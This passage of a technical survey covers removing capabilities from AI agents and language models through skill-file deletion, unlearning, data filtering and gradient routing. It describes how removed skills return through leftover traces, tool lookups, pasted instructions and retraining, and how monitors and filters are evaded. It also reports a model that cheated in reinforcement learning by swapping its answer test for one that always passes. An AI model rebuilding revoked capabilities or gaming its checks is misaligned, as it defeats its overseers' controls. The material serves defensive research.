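The company's office agent might fail every test of network scanning on the day that capability is removed, yet be scanning again a month later. The agent may find a leftover copy of the deleted skill file, write a new one, or look up the procedure with its tools. A person may also paste instructions into a request or train the model again. These routes require different kinds of access, and some work better against one removal method than the other.

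| Route | What it requires | Against deleted skill files | Against unlearned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover copy | A transcript, cache or memory entry that the agent can read | Works | Works if the model can still follow the copy |
| Rewriting | A model that can work out the procedure | Works | Harder, because the model has less to write from |
| Tools | Search results, manuals or a database on the subject | Works | Works |
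| Instructions in the request | A person who has the instructions | Works | Can work even after exact unlearning |
| Further training | Control of the weights, and examples to train on | Works by putting the skill into the weights | Works against most methods |

### Leftover copies

Deleting network-check does not remove its residual copies, such as an old transcript that quotes it or a memory entry that summarises it. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to uninstalling a phone app, which can leave behind files and database entries that other apps later misuse. They built a benchmark of 160 cases to test whether an agent could rebuild a skill after its owner revoked it.

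In each of the 88 attack cases, the agent starts with leftover material and needs several steps to turn it into a working skill. It might read an old transcript, summarise the settings in it, and register a new tool that uses them. An attack succeeds only if an automatic check finds a result such as a saved helper program, a registered tool or a simulated run, so reading or discussing the material is not enough. With no defence, all 88 attacks succeeded.

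The defence, also called OBLIVION, has two parts. Before the agent starts, cleanup software searches the skill registry, memory, files, transcripts and tool descriptions for traces of the revoked skill, and deletes or disables them. While the agent works, a monitor labels anything that comes from a remaining trace and keeps the label attached when the agent summarises or reworks the material. The agent may read labelled material, but the monitor checks any step that would save it in a form the agent could use later. With this defence, 10 of the 88 attacks (11.4%) succeeded, compared with 66 under an earlier version with a narrower set of rules.

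The defence may be weaker in practice than 11.4% suggests. The monitor can block a step, or only log it and let it go ahead. Shan and colleagues report a blocking rate of 8.1% and a logging rate of 45.6%. If these are shares of the 160 cases, the monitor blocked about 13 and logged about 73, so blocking would explain at most 13 of the 78 failed attacks. The others may have failed because of the cleanup, or because the benchmark counts a logged attack as a failure. Shan and colleagues caution that logging is not evidence of enforcement in a live system.

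The defence also interferes with harmless work that resembles rebuilding a skill, such as writing a new helper program or summarising an archive. On 128 such tasks, with responses from a DeepSeek model, the defence lowered the pass rate from 84.4% to 74.2%, and a more aggressive version lowered it to 18.8%. Task Shield, an existing defence that checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped all 88 attacks but also failed all 64 of the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

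Shan and colleagues put enough material in every attack case to rebuild the skill, and they chose the route in advance. Their result without a defence, 88 out of 88, shows that such a route can work when copies exist. It doesn't estimate how often deleted skills return in real systems, and there is little evidence on how often such copies exist. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of agent memory, because a system can pass its tasks while a deleted fact still affects its answers through a summary or cache. It recommends tracing everything derived from the deleted material, removing it, and rebuilding the memory from sources the agent is still allowed to use.

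Thorough deletion can remove a capability, at least for a while. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes on what they learned. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, and to build more, an agent has to make blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes. It then built two towers on average, down from six, and its scores on three other goals did not change. But each test run lasted only an hour. Almost all 13 agents had discovered the trick on their own during the 30 hours, so this one might have found it again with more time.

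### Rewriting a retired skill

An agent that maintains its own skill library may write a replacement for a missing skill. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent revises or regenerates a skill that fails its tests or produces wrong results, and can drop skills from its catalog that keep failing or go unused.

The record of past attempts often survives a deletion, and the agent can use it to build a new version. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that deletes a skill from the current catalog after five consecutive rounds without use but keeps the history of attempts. A skill can also leave the library because it did well. A "promotion agent" turns it into a standing rule, which the harness includes in every later prompt to the coding agent. An administrator who looks only at the library would see the skill disappear in both cases, even though the coding agent now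 uses the promoted skill all the time.

A model with no record and no chance to test its work will probably write a poor replacement. When Guo and colleagues had models rewrite skills for logic questions 30 times without feedback, average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. This evidence is indirect because the models started from an expert's file rather than from nothing, but SkillsBench agents also got poor results with skill files they wrote themselves. The office agent should do better because it can test a scan before saving the procedure.

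Some libraries are designed to stop retired skills from returning, mainly to avoid collecting the same bad advice again. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill two scores. The utility score tracks the agent's results on tasks that used the skill, and the confidence score goes up or down by one when a reviewing model votes for or against the skill. If either score falls too low, the skill goes into a "graveyard", and no new skill may use its name. On a spreadsheet benchmark, accuracy was 56.5% with the full system and 50.4% without the graveyard.

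Blocking a skill by name would not stop the same content from coming back under another name. SELM compares names letter by letter, so if network-check were in the graveyard, the agent could save identical instructions as "find-weak-machines". Hu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that equivalent skills with different names can get through, and suggest comparing the skills' meanings. The graveyard also holds at most 50 names, so retiring more skills than that would leave some unblocked.

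*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes TrackRL, a system that trains a model while building its skill library. TrackRL rejects a proposed skill that is too similar to a current one or to one it has removed as harmful. This should catch an exact copy with a new name, but it could miss the same procedure written in different words or using a different scanning program. A stricter check might catch those, but it would also start rejecting legitimate skills such as asset-inventory, which shares two of network-check's four steps.

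"Harmful" also has a narrow meaning in TrackRL. During training, the system gives the model a skill in some randomly chosen attempts at a task and withholds it in others. The difference in success rate is the skill's utility, and TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only if its utility is negative by more than the margin of error. One such skill had lowered the success rate by 11 points. TrackRL would therefore keep a dangerous skill that raises the success rate.

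TrackRL retires other skills because the model has learned to do without them, and it doesn't block them from returning. If the model later forgets the task and fails at it, the system can write the skill again. Zhu and colleagues intend this because they want a capable agent. A company that wants to keep a capability out would need to test what each proposed skill file lets the agent do, whatever the file's name or wording.

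### Looking up what the weights have lost

Neither deletion nor unlearning changes what an agent can find on the web. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen and colleagues found that models with tools could recover much of what unlearning had suppressed. They scored answers to questions about public figures by the percentage of the correct answer's words that appeared in order in the model's response. An unlearned model scored 24 points higher in agent software with tools than it did outside that software. To check that the tools were responsible, they switched them off and ran the model in the same software, where it scored only 1.2 points higher than outside it.

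Coding agents also go back for material they have lost. For *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), researchers deleted parts of an agent's working history but left the original files in place. Normally, 9 of every 100 file reads by one agent repeated an earlier read. In one setup with complete deletion, that rate was 7.5 times as high.

Chen and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The developer first unlearns the facts from the weights in the usual way. The model then works as an agent with search tools, and a second model scores each complete run. On a forgotten subject, a refusal or an uninformative answer earns 1 point. Searching for the answer without exposing it loses half a point, bringing up related information loses 1 point, and revealing the answer loses 2. On other subjects, a correct and helpful answer earns 1 point and a needless refusal loses 1, so the model can't score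 well by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In the table, lower scores mean the model produced less of the forgotten material. The first stage used negative preference optimization (NPO) in every row.

| Subject and model | Original, with tools | After stage one, no tools | After stage one, with tools | After stage two, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
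| Public figures, Qwen-3-4B | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Public figures, Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Public figures, Qwen-3-8B | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Books, Qwen-3-4B | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

Ordinary unlearning may achieve little in an agent, as Qwen-3-8B shows. It lost more knowledge of public figures than the two smaller models did, but with tools it scored almost the same as the original model. The second stage removed at least two-thirds of what the tools had restored in the first four rows, and a little under half in the last.

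The remedy also worked with search tools the model had not practised with, where Qwen-3-4B scored 46.7. It worked less well when the prompt required a lookup. The highest score under such prompts was 59.6, compared with 89.9 after the first stage alone. Qwen-3-4B also lost some related knowledge that it should have kept, and its score on that measure fell from 60.6 to 55.8, although the 8B model's score improved.

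The second stage makes the model less likely to look up certain subjects and reveal the answers. This helps when the model does its own searching, but a person can also run the search and paste the result into the request.

### Instructions in the request

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning cannot by itself keep a capable model from doing a forbidden task. Their argument has four premises:

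1. A language model can often do a task that was absent from its training if the prompt describes the task. Researchers call this in-context learning.
2. Complex knowledge consists of simpler pieces. In the paper's example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat.
3. Unlearning a complex idea leaves the pieces in the model, because permitted knowledge needs them too. A model that has unlearned tigers still uses "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras.
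4. A user can therefore define the missing idea in the prompt, even under a different name, and the model can reason with it again.

Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one, and X̂ the material that the developer removed. The conclusion is that for some prompt

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, the unlearned model responds to the removed material much as the original did.

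A capability can come back even after exact unlearning, because a model that never trained on the material can still learn it from a prompt. Filtering the subject out of the training data from the start would not prevent this either. A skill file is such a prompt, so an employee who kept a copy of network-check could give it to an agent whose model had unlearned scanning, and the agent might scan again.

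Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiments, but SkillsBench supports the first premise. Agents passed its task on detecting network intrusions only when they had the skill file. Nobody had applied unlearning to those models, so the result shows only that a file can supply an ability the agent does not otherwise demonstrate.

The third premise may not always hold, because some methods do damage the pieces. RMU scrambles a model's activations on text about the hazardous subject, and a skill file in the prompt is text about that subject. A model after RMU might be unable to follow network-check even with the file in its prompt. But the model would also get worse at related harmless tasks, since RMU cut scores on harmless questions near the target by about half. Shumailov and colleagues expect the same trade-off in their example, where a model that lost the concepts "big" and "striped" would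 also get worse at zebras.

Someone must also have the instructions. Scanning guides are easy to find, but if the only description of an unpublished flaw was in a folder that the company has deleted, nobody can paste it in. A person who already has complete instructions gains little from a chatbot that repeats them but much more from an agent that carries them out, so the argument is stronger for agents than for the chat models that researchers mostly had in mind in 2024.

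Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They do not expect filters to catch everything either, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which chemical recipe is worth pursuing.

Sometimes naming a skill in the prompt is enough to bring it back. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on one family of skills after another, so that it could use them without skill files. After training on a later family, the model failed all 408 requests that called for the earlier one. When the researchers added the names of the skills each request needed, without the steps or the values to fill in, the same model completed 69.85% of the requests. The names gave away part of the expected answer, but that cannot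 explain the recovery, because the model from before the skill training completed none of the requests when given the same names.

The model in this experiment had forgotten through ordinary training on other skills, not through deliberate unlearning. As Qiu and colleagues continued training on the later family, success with the names fell from between 77% and 85% to 59% under one training method, 58% under another and zero under a third. But for a time, a few words could bring back an ability that had scored zero on hundreds of requests, so a tester who relied on that score would have wrongly concluded that the skill was gone.

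### Further training

Anyone who has an unlearned model's weights can train it again, which researchers call relearning. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Deeb and Roger reported in 2024 that retraining produced recovery rates above 88% for the leading unlearning methods.

One test distinguishes relearning from ordinary learning. A researcher divides the facts to be unlearned into two groups, chosen so that knowing one helps as little as possible in guessing the other, and unlearns both. The researcher then retrains the model on the first group and tests it on the second. If it answers correctly, the weights must still have held the second group of facts, because the retraining did not supply them.

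Relearning can also happen by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites work from 2025 in which further training on harmless, unrelated tasks undid the unlearning. A company that downloads an unlearned model and trains it on old support requests could therefore restore the removed ability, and would not notice unless it tested for it again.

The same paper offers an explanation. The directions in which a model's activations vary most, which are the ones that unlearning mainly changes, carry patterns that many texts share. Retraining on any related text pushes the shared patterns back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses in one direction is about

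1 − e^(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c · T is 5, a direction with a variance of 1 recovers 99% of the change, while a direction with a variance of 0.01 recovers only 5%. An attacker with a limited budget would therefore undo changes in the minor directions much more slowly.

The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the main directions from the activations before calculating the forgetting loss, so training can lower the loss only through the minor ones. CIR, a method from 2025, similarly filters each update to the weights. The researchers added both to a basic method, MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers differ from the original outputs. They then ran the two-group test on each version, using Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on the second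 group of questions, with the last column calculated from the other scores. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Questions | Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
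| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

This is a large improvement on 2024, with little loss of general knowledge. The version with both additions scored 64.7% on MMLU after the cybersecurity unlearning, compared with 65.1% for the original model. MCU needs CIR to work well. Without it, MCU lowered cybersecurity accuracy after retraining only from 55.8% to 52.0%. The combination also reduced relearning in two models from other families.

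The test measures knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how fast an agent would relearn a procedure such as scanning. The researchers also did not test prompt attacks or quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory and can revive unlearned knowledge. Shankar and colleagues hold that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting because the possible attackers include people who control the weights, and by that standard even 9% is too much.

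Even if a model truly forgot a subject, a determined owner of the weights could teach it again. A model that never knew how to scan a network can learn from enough examples. At most, unlearning can make relearning take as much effort as learning for the first time.

### How weights and files make up for each other

An agent can keep a capability after its skill file is deleted if the model's weights have learned the skill. TrackRL trains models with this aim. On simulated household tasks, its base model succeeded 19.3% of the time. After training with a skill library, the model succeeded 72.7% of the time with no skills in the prompt, compared with 58.6% for reinforcement learning without a library. In one case, the model's estimated success rate without a particular skill rose from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.97. The skill no longer helped, so TrackRL retired it with almost no loss to the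 agent.

A file can also restore what was unlearned from the weights, as the argument by Shumailov and colleagues implies, and so can a note in the agent's memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, use "backflow" for effects in both directions between memory and weights. An entry in memory can reintroduce what the weights have lost, and retrieving an entry can reactivate traces that remain in the weights. Their method removes the target from both, along with memory entries that depend on the deleted ones. On medical questions, it reduced traces of private information in both places with limited damage to the rest.

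The office agent could keep its ability to scan the whole time if scanning is removed from one place at a time. After the company deletes network-check, the model still knows the general method. If the provider later makes the model unlearn that method, the agent may still have the commands from last month's scan in its memory. If anyone then trains the model on records of the agent's past work, it can relearn the skill from those commands, which puts the skill back in its weights.

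## Capabilities left out or isolated during training

Unlearning is hard because ordinary training spreads a skill over weights that also serve other purposes. A developer who plans ahead can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping texts on a subject out of the training data, or by confining what the model learns from those texts to a separate set of weights. The developer can later set those weights to zero, which is about as simple as deleting a folder.

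### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes texts on an unwanted subject before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searches each document for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 texts on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that look hazardous. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms, which removes 8.4% of the main training set.

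Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered. On one test of hazardous biology, in which the models rated each possible answer without being shown the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. Models protected by methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. One such method is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

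O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training texts. For network scanning, such texts are easy to find because the manuals are public.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further and given the abstract.

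O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could store the hazardous knowledge in a database and let the model read it only when serving trusted users. Such a database resembles a skill file, and deleting it should remove most of the capability, because the weights never contained the knowledge.

Filtering can also remove little. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained models at Anthropic with and without texts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. This cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, but that margin was small to begin with. When the researchers added a second classifier to the filter, the one that had best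 recognised hazardous text in a preliminary test, the model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Network scanning is only partly that kind of precise knowledge, since it also draws on general programming skill and knowledge of networks.

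### Filtering single tokens

A document about another subject can contain a few sentences on the unwanted one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from short quotations in its English training documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such passages or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

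Rathi and Radford instead classified each token separately. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the training text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a neutral marker replaces them.

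The largest model trained with the neutral marker predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse on biology, and did no worse on other subjects. The researchers then trained the largest models on medical text. The model trained with the neutral marker needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model unlearned with RMU did.

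The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more in its prompt.

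### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) trains a model on all the data but controls which weights store which knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia.

Before training, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads in every layer, and 64 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, for biology. Attention heads carry information between the words of a text. During training, each text's label determined which weights made the prediction and which ones then changed.

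| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, the training program calculated changes to all the weights as usual but applied only those to the reserved weights. For text labelled as another subject, it switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The researchers treated 90% of the non-biology text as unlabelled. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

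They compared the resulting model with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only articles classed as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The SGTM model was worse than both at predicting biology articles. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. SGTM slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as training an ordinary model with 5% less computing power (the paper also gives 6%).

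Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps after unlearning with RMU, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after either strict filtering or SGTM. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering may partly reflect its lower general performance. The lead disappeared in the later steps when the researchers compared SGTM with weakly filtered models that they had stopped training early to equalise general performance.

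SGTM can do better than a filter because it still works when some labels are missing. If a filter misses a biology article, the article trains the whole model. In SGTM, the reserved weights already hold knowledge of biology, so an unlabelled biology article still mostly changes those weights, an effect researchers call absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks into the other weights by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7% of the unlabeled tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but nobody knows whether the trend continues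 in commercial models, which are far larger. The experiments also measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small can't do the hazardous tasks that would provide a direct test.

### A core with detachable modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend the idea to several subjects at once. In the design that Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe, each layer has a large core for general knowledge and one small module for each specialised subject. The output of the layer is

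h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it with a probability that the developer chooses. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module so that the core works with or without modules. To remove virology after training, the developer sets the virology module's m to zero in every layer.

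Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of subjects. LoRA starts from a model trained only on general text and trains a small add-on to its weights for each subject. The developer can attach each add-on or leave it off. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a fully trained model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

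The first test used two million simple children's stories, with four of the 48 topics as the specialised subjects. The scores are compute ratios. A ratio of 1 means a model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
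|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores were very close to filtering's in every column. After MaxEnt, a little further training almost fully restored performance on the removed topics. LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but it also did worse on general stories, so those low scores may partly reflect general weakness. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, presumably because a simple story about aliens uses mostly the same language as other simple stories.

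A second test used models with 800 million weights and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and LoRA again roughly matched filtering, and further training again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. The attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would bring back part of the ability even in filtered models.

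GRAM had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. The score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, which both had to treat the unlabelled text as general. The researchers attribute the advantage to absorption, as in SGTM, but have not confirmed it.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With GRAM, LoRA and filtering, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. The researchers note that larger models are still better at these subjects than smaller ones. Resistance to further training also improved with size, but this is less impressive because the attacker's half a million tokens were a smaller share of the larger models' training data. The researchers ran each method only once at 2 and 5 billion weights.

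The GRAM researchers list several other limits. They don't know how instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, would affect the separation. They measured only how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out tasks. A production version would add a lot of complexity, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used GRAM in its production models when the paper appeared in July 2026. The most basic limit is that some subjects may overlap too much for any method to separate.

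### How far a module resembles a skill file

A GRAM module has some of the convenience of a skill file. A provider can remove it in one step, without further training, and put it back just as easily. The provider can also offer different combinations of modules to different customers, and four modules give 16 combinations. In the 800-million-weight model, virology scores stayed steady when all four modules were on. Switching on all the LoRA add-ons together, by contrast, made every score worse.

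This convenience comes from preparing the weights during training. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tried to get something similar from an existing model. They adapted it to let them turn down parts of each layer separately, then searched for settings that weakened its ability in one hazardous subject at a time. On questions not used in the search, the biology and chemistry settings had at most half their earlier effect, and the cybersecurity setting no longer lowered the score at all. Settings that did little harm individually could also damage other abilities when combined.

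A module is much harder to inspect than a skill file. An administrator can read network-check and delete a single clause, but a module is a block of numbers whose contents can be discovered only through testing. The developer also determines what a module covers by choosing its training texts. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. If the office agent's model had such a module, removing it to prevent scanning would probably also make the agent worse at finding network faults.

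*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), a related project, divides knowledge more finely by giving each source its own combination of removable neurons. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one article, the model lost most of the facts that had appeared only in that article. This method would suit a request to delete one document, but instructions for scanning a network appear in many documents.

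Removing a module may also leave part of the ability in the core. Some of this leakage is deliberate, because the core learns from specialised text too. In the children's stories experiment, when the core never learned from the four special topics, those topics scored 0.69 with their modules off and 0.88 with them on. When the core always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04. Training the core on specialised text therefore improves results with the module on but makes removal less complete. Leakage can also come from wrong labels. The general text in the larger experiment included educational web pages, and any page that explained network scanning would have trained the core on that topic.

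Anyone who holds the weights can train the core on the missing subject, as they can with a filtered model. If the provider releases the weights with the module merely switched off, an attacker can restore the ability in full without any training by setting the module's m back to 1. The provider therefore has to delete the module's weights before release.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example by pasting in a copy of network-check. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering. GRAM probably is too, though Roland and colleagues did not test this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that a model trained without a capability may gain it through search tools.

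### Deciding before training

A developer has to choose what to filter or isolate before the training that teaches it. The company can delete the network-check skill file at any time, but a developer can detach a scanning module only from a model that was trained with one. The developer must also predict which subjects will turn out to be dangerous and label the texts accordingly. If a new concern comes up later, the developer has to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

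Models go through several stages of training, however, so a developer can still isolate what a model will learn in a later stage. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two small sets of new weights to an existing model with eight billion weights. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat, for example by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. When a monitor detected cheating, training on that attempt updated only the second set of new weights. By the end, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with both sets in place. After the researchers removed the second set, it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before the training.

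A skill may be harder to isolate than a tendency such as cheating. But the experiment suggests a precaution for a company that plans to train its agent's model on records of past work. The company could use the records of network scans to train only a separate add-on, and leave that add-on out of the office agent. The model would still contain the knowledge of scanning from its original training.

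## What removal costs

Removing a capability from an agent involves four tasks: carrying out the removal, finding everything that has to go, testing the result, and repeating the work whenever the model or the skill library changes. The removal itself takes seconds with an uninstall command and can take hours with an unlearning run, but with either method the other three tasks can take much longer.

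### Deleting files

To delete a skill file, an administrator needs permission to change files but no access to the model's weights. The administrator can also limit the deletion to one deployment. For example, the IT department could remove the network-check skill from the office agent that every employee uses and keep it in a second agent for its own staff. If the deletion breaks something, the administrator can restore the folder from a backup. An intruder could do the same, so the company has to protect the backup.

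Finding the copies takes more work, because public skill collections don't record which files people copied from which. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, searched 137,470 public skills for copies. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, but 66.8% had at least one match, which might be renamed or partly rewritten. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

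The search program ran on a single machine with 32 GB of memory, so most of the work is people reading its results. In a test, it found 139 of 150 pairs of copies, and the 11 it missed had all changed substantially in both wording and code. It also wrongly flagged 7 of 150 pairs that were not copies. At that rate, comparing network-check with 200 other skills would produce about nine false matches. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing security-related code and found 6,376 related ones. Of these, 2,676 contained the same kind of code, and someone would have to read the other 3,700 to find out whether they mattered.

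An ability removed by deleting a skill file may return with a better model. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* notes that skill files for tasks a model can't do reliably may become unnecessary as models improve, and suggests rerunning tests after each model update. If a new model passes without the file, it has the ability the company tried to remove.

A company that rents its model can't avoid such updates for long. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks for a preview model. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching. Those requests cover the agent's ordinary work, so the customer would have to add its own tests for network scanning. A company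 that downloads the weights instead can keep a model it has already tested for as long as it likes.

### What unlearning requires

Unlearning has more requirements, and a customer of a closed model usually can't meet them.

| Requirement | Model's developer | Company with downloaded weights | Customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that it can change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forget set | Can collect or write one | Can collect or write one | Can write one but can't train on it |
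| Retain set | Often has the original training data | Usually needs substitute texts | Can write one but can't train on it |
| Repeated training runs for tuning | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | No |

Some closed-model customers could once do part of this through fine-tuning services, which train a private version of a model on a customer's examples. OpenAI closed its self-serve version to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Even developers may lack the original training software they need, or detailed records of where the data came from, according to Yoon and colleagues.

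The training involved in unlearning takes much less time and computation than retraining. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining small image classifiers took an average of 701 seconds on one dataset, while the fastest unlearning method took 7.8 seconds and the paper's own method took 60. These timings are rough because several jobs shared one GPU. The difference can be far larger for language models, whose original training takes much longer. *FAME* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that unlearning can use less than 1/100,000 of the computation of retraining.

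Preparing the examples can take longer than the training. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three code-writing models from using outdated functions in Python libraries. They started from the same 145 functions for every model. For each unfinished piece of code, they had the model write five completions and kept the example only if an outdated function appeared. The resulting forget sets had 3,043, 2,117 and 2,586 examples. A company using this approach would have to build a new forget set for every new model, although software did most of the work in this study.

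Tuning adds further runs, because small changes in the settings can decide whether unlearning works, and a developer has to test the model from each run to find the one worth keeping. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. They combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and tried eight learning rates, which control the size of each training step. At a rate of 0.000007, the model still solved 83% of the multiplication and division problems. At 0.000008, it solved 1.5% of them but still solved about 82% of the addition and subtraction problems. At 0.00002, its addition and subtraction score fell to 18%.

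### One model, many users

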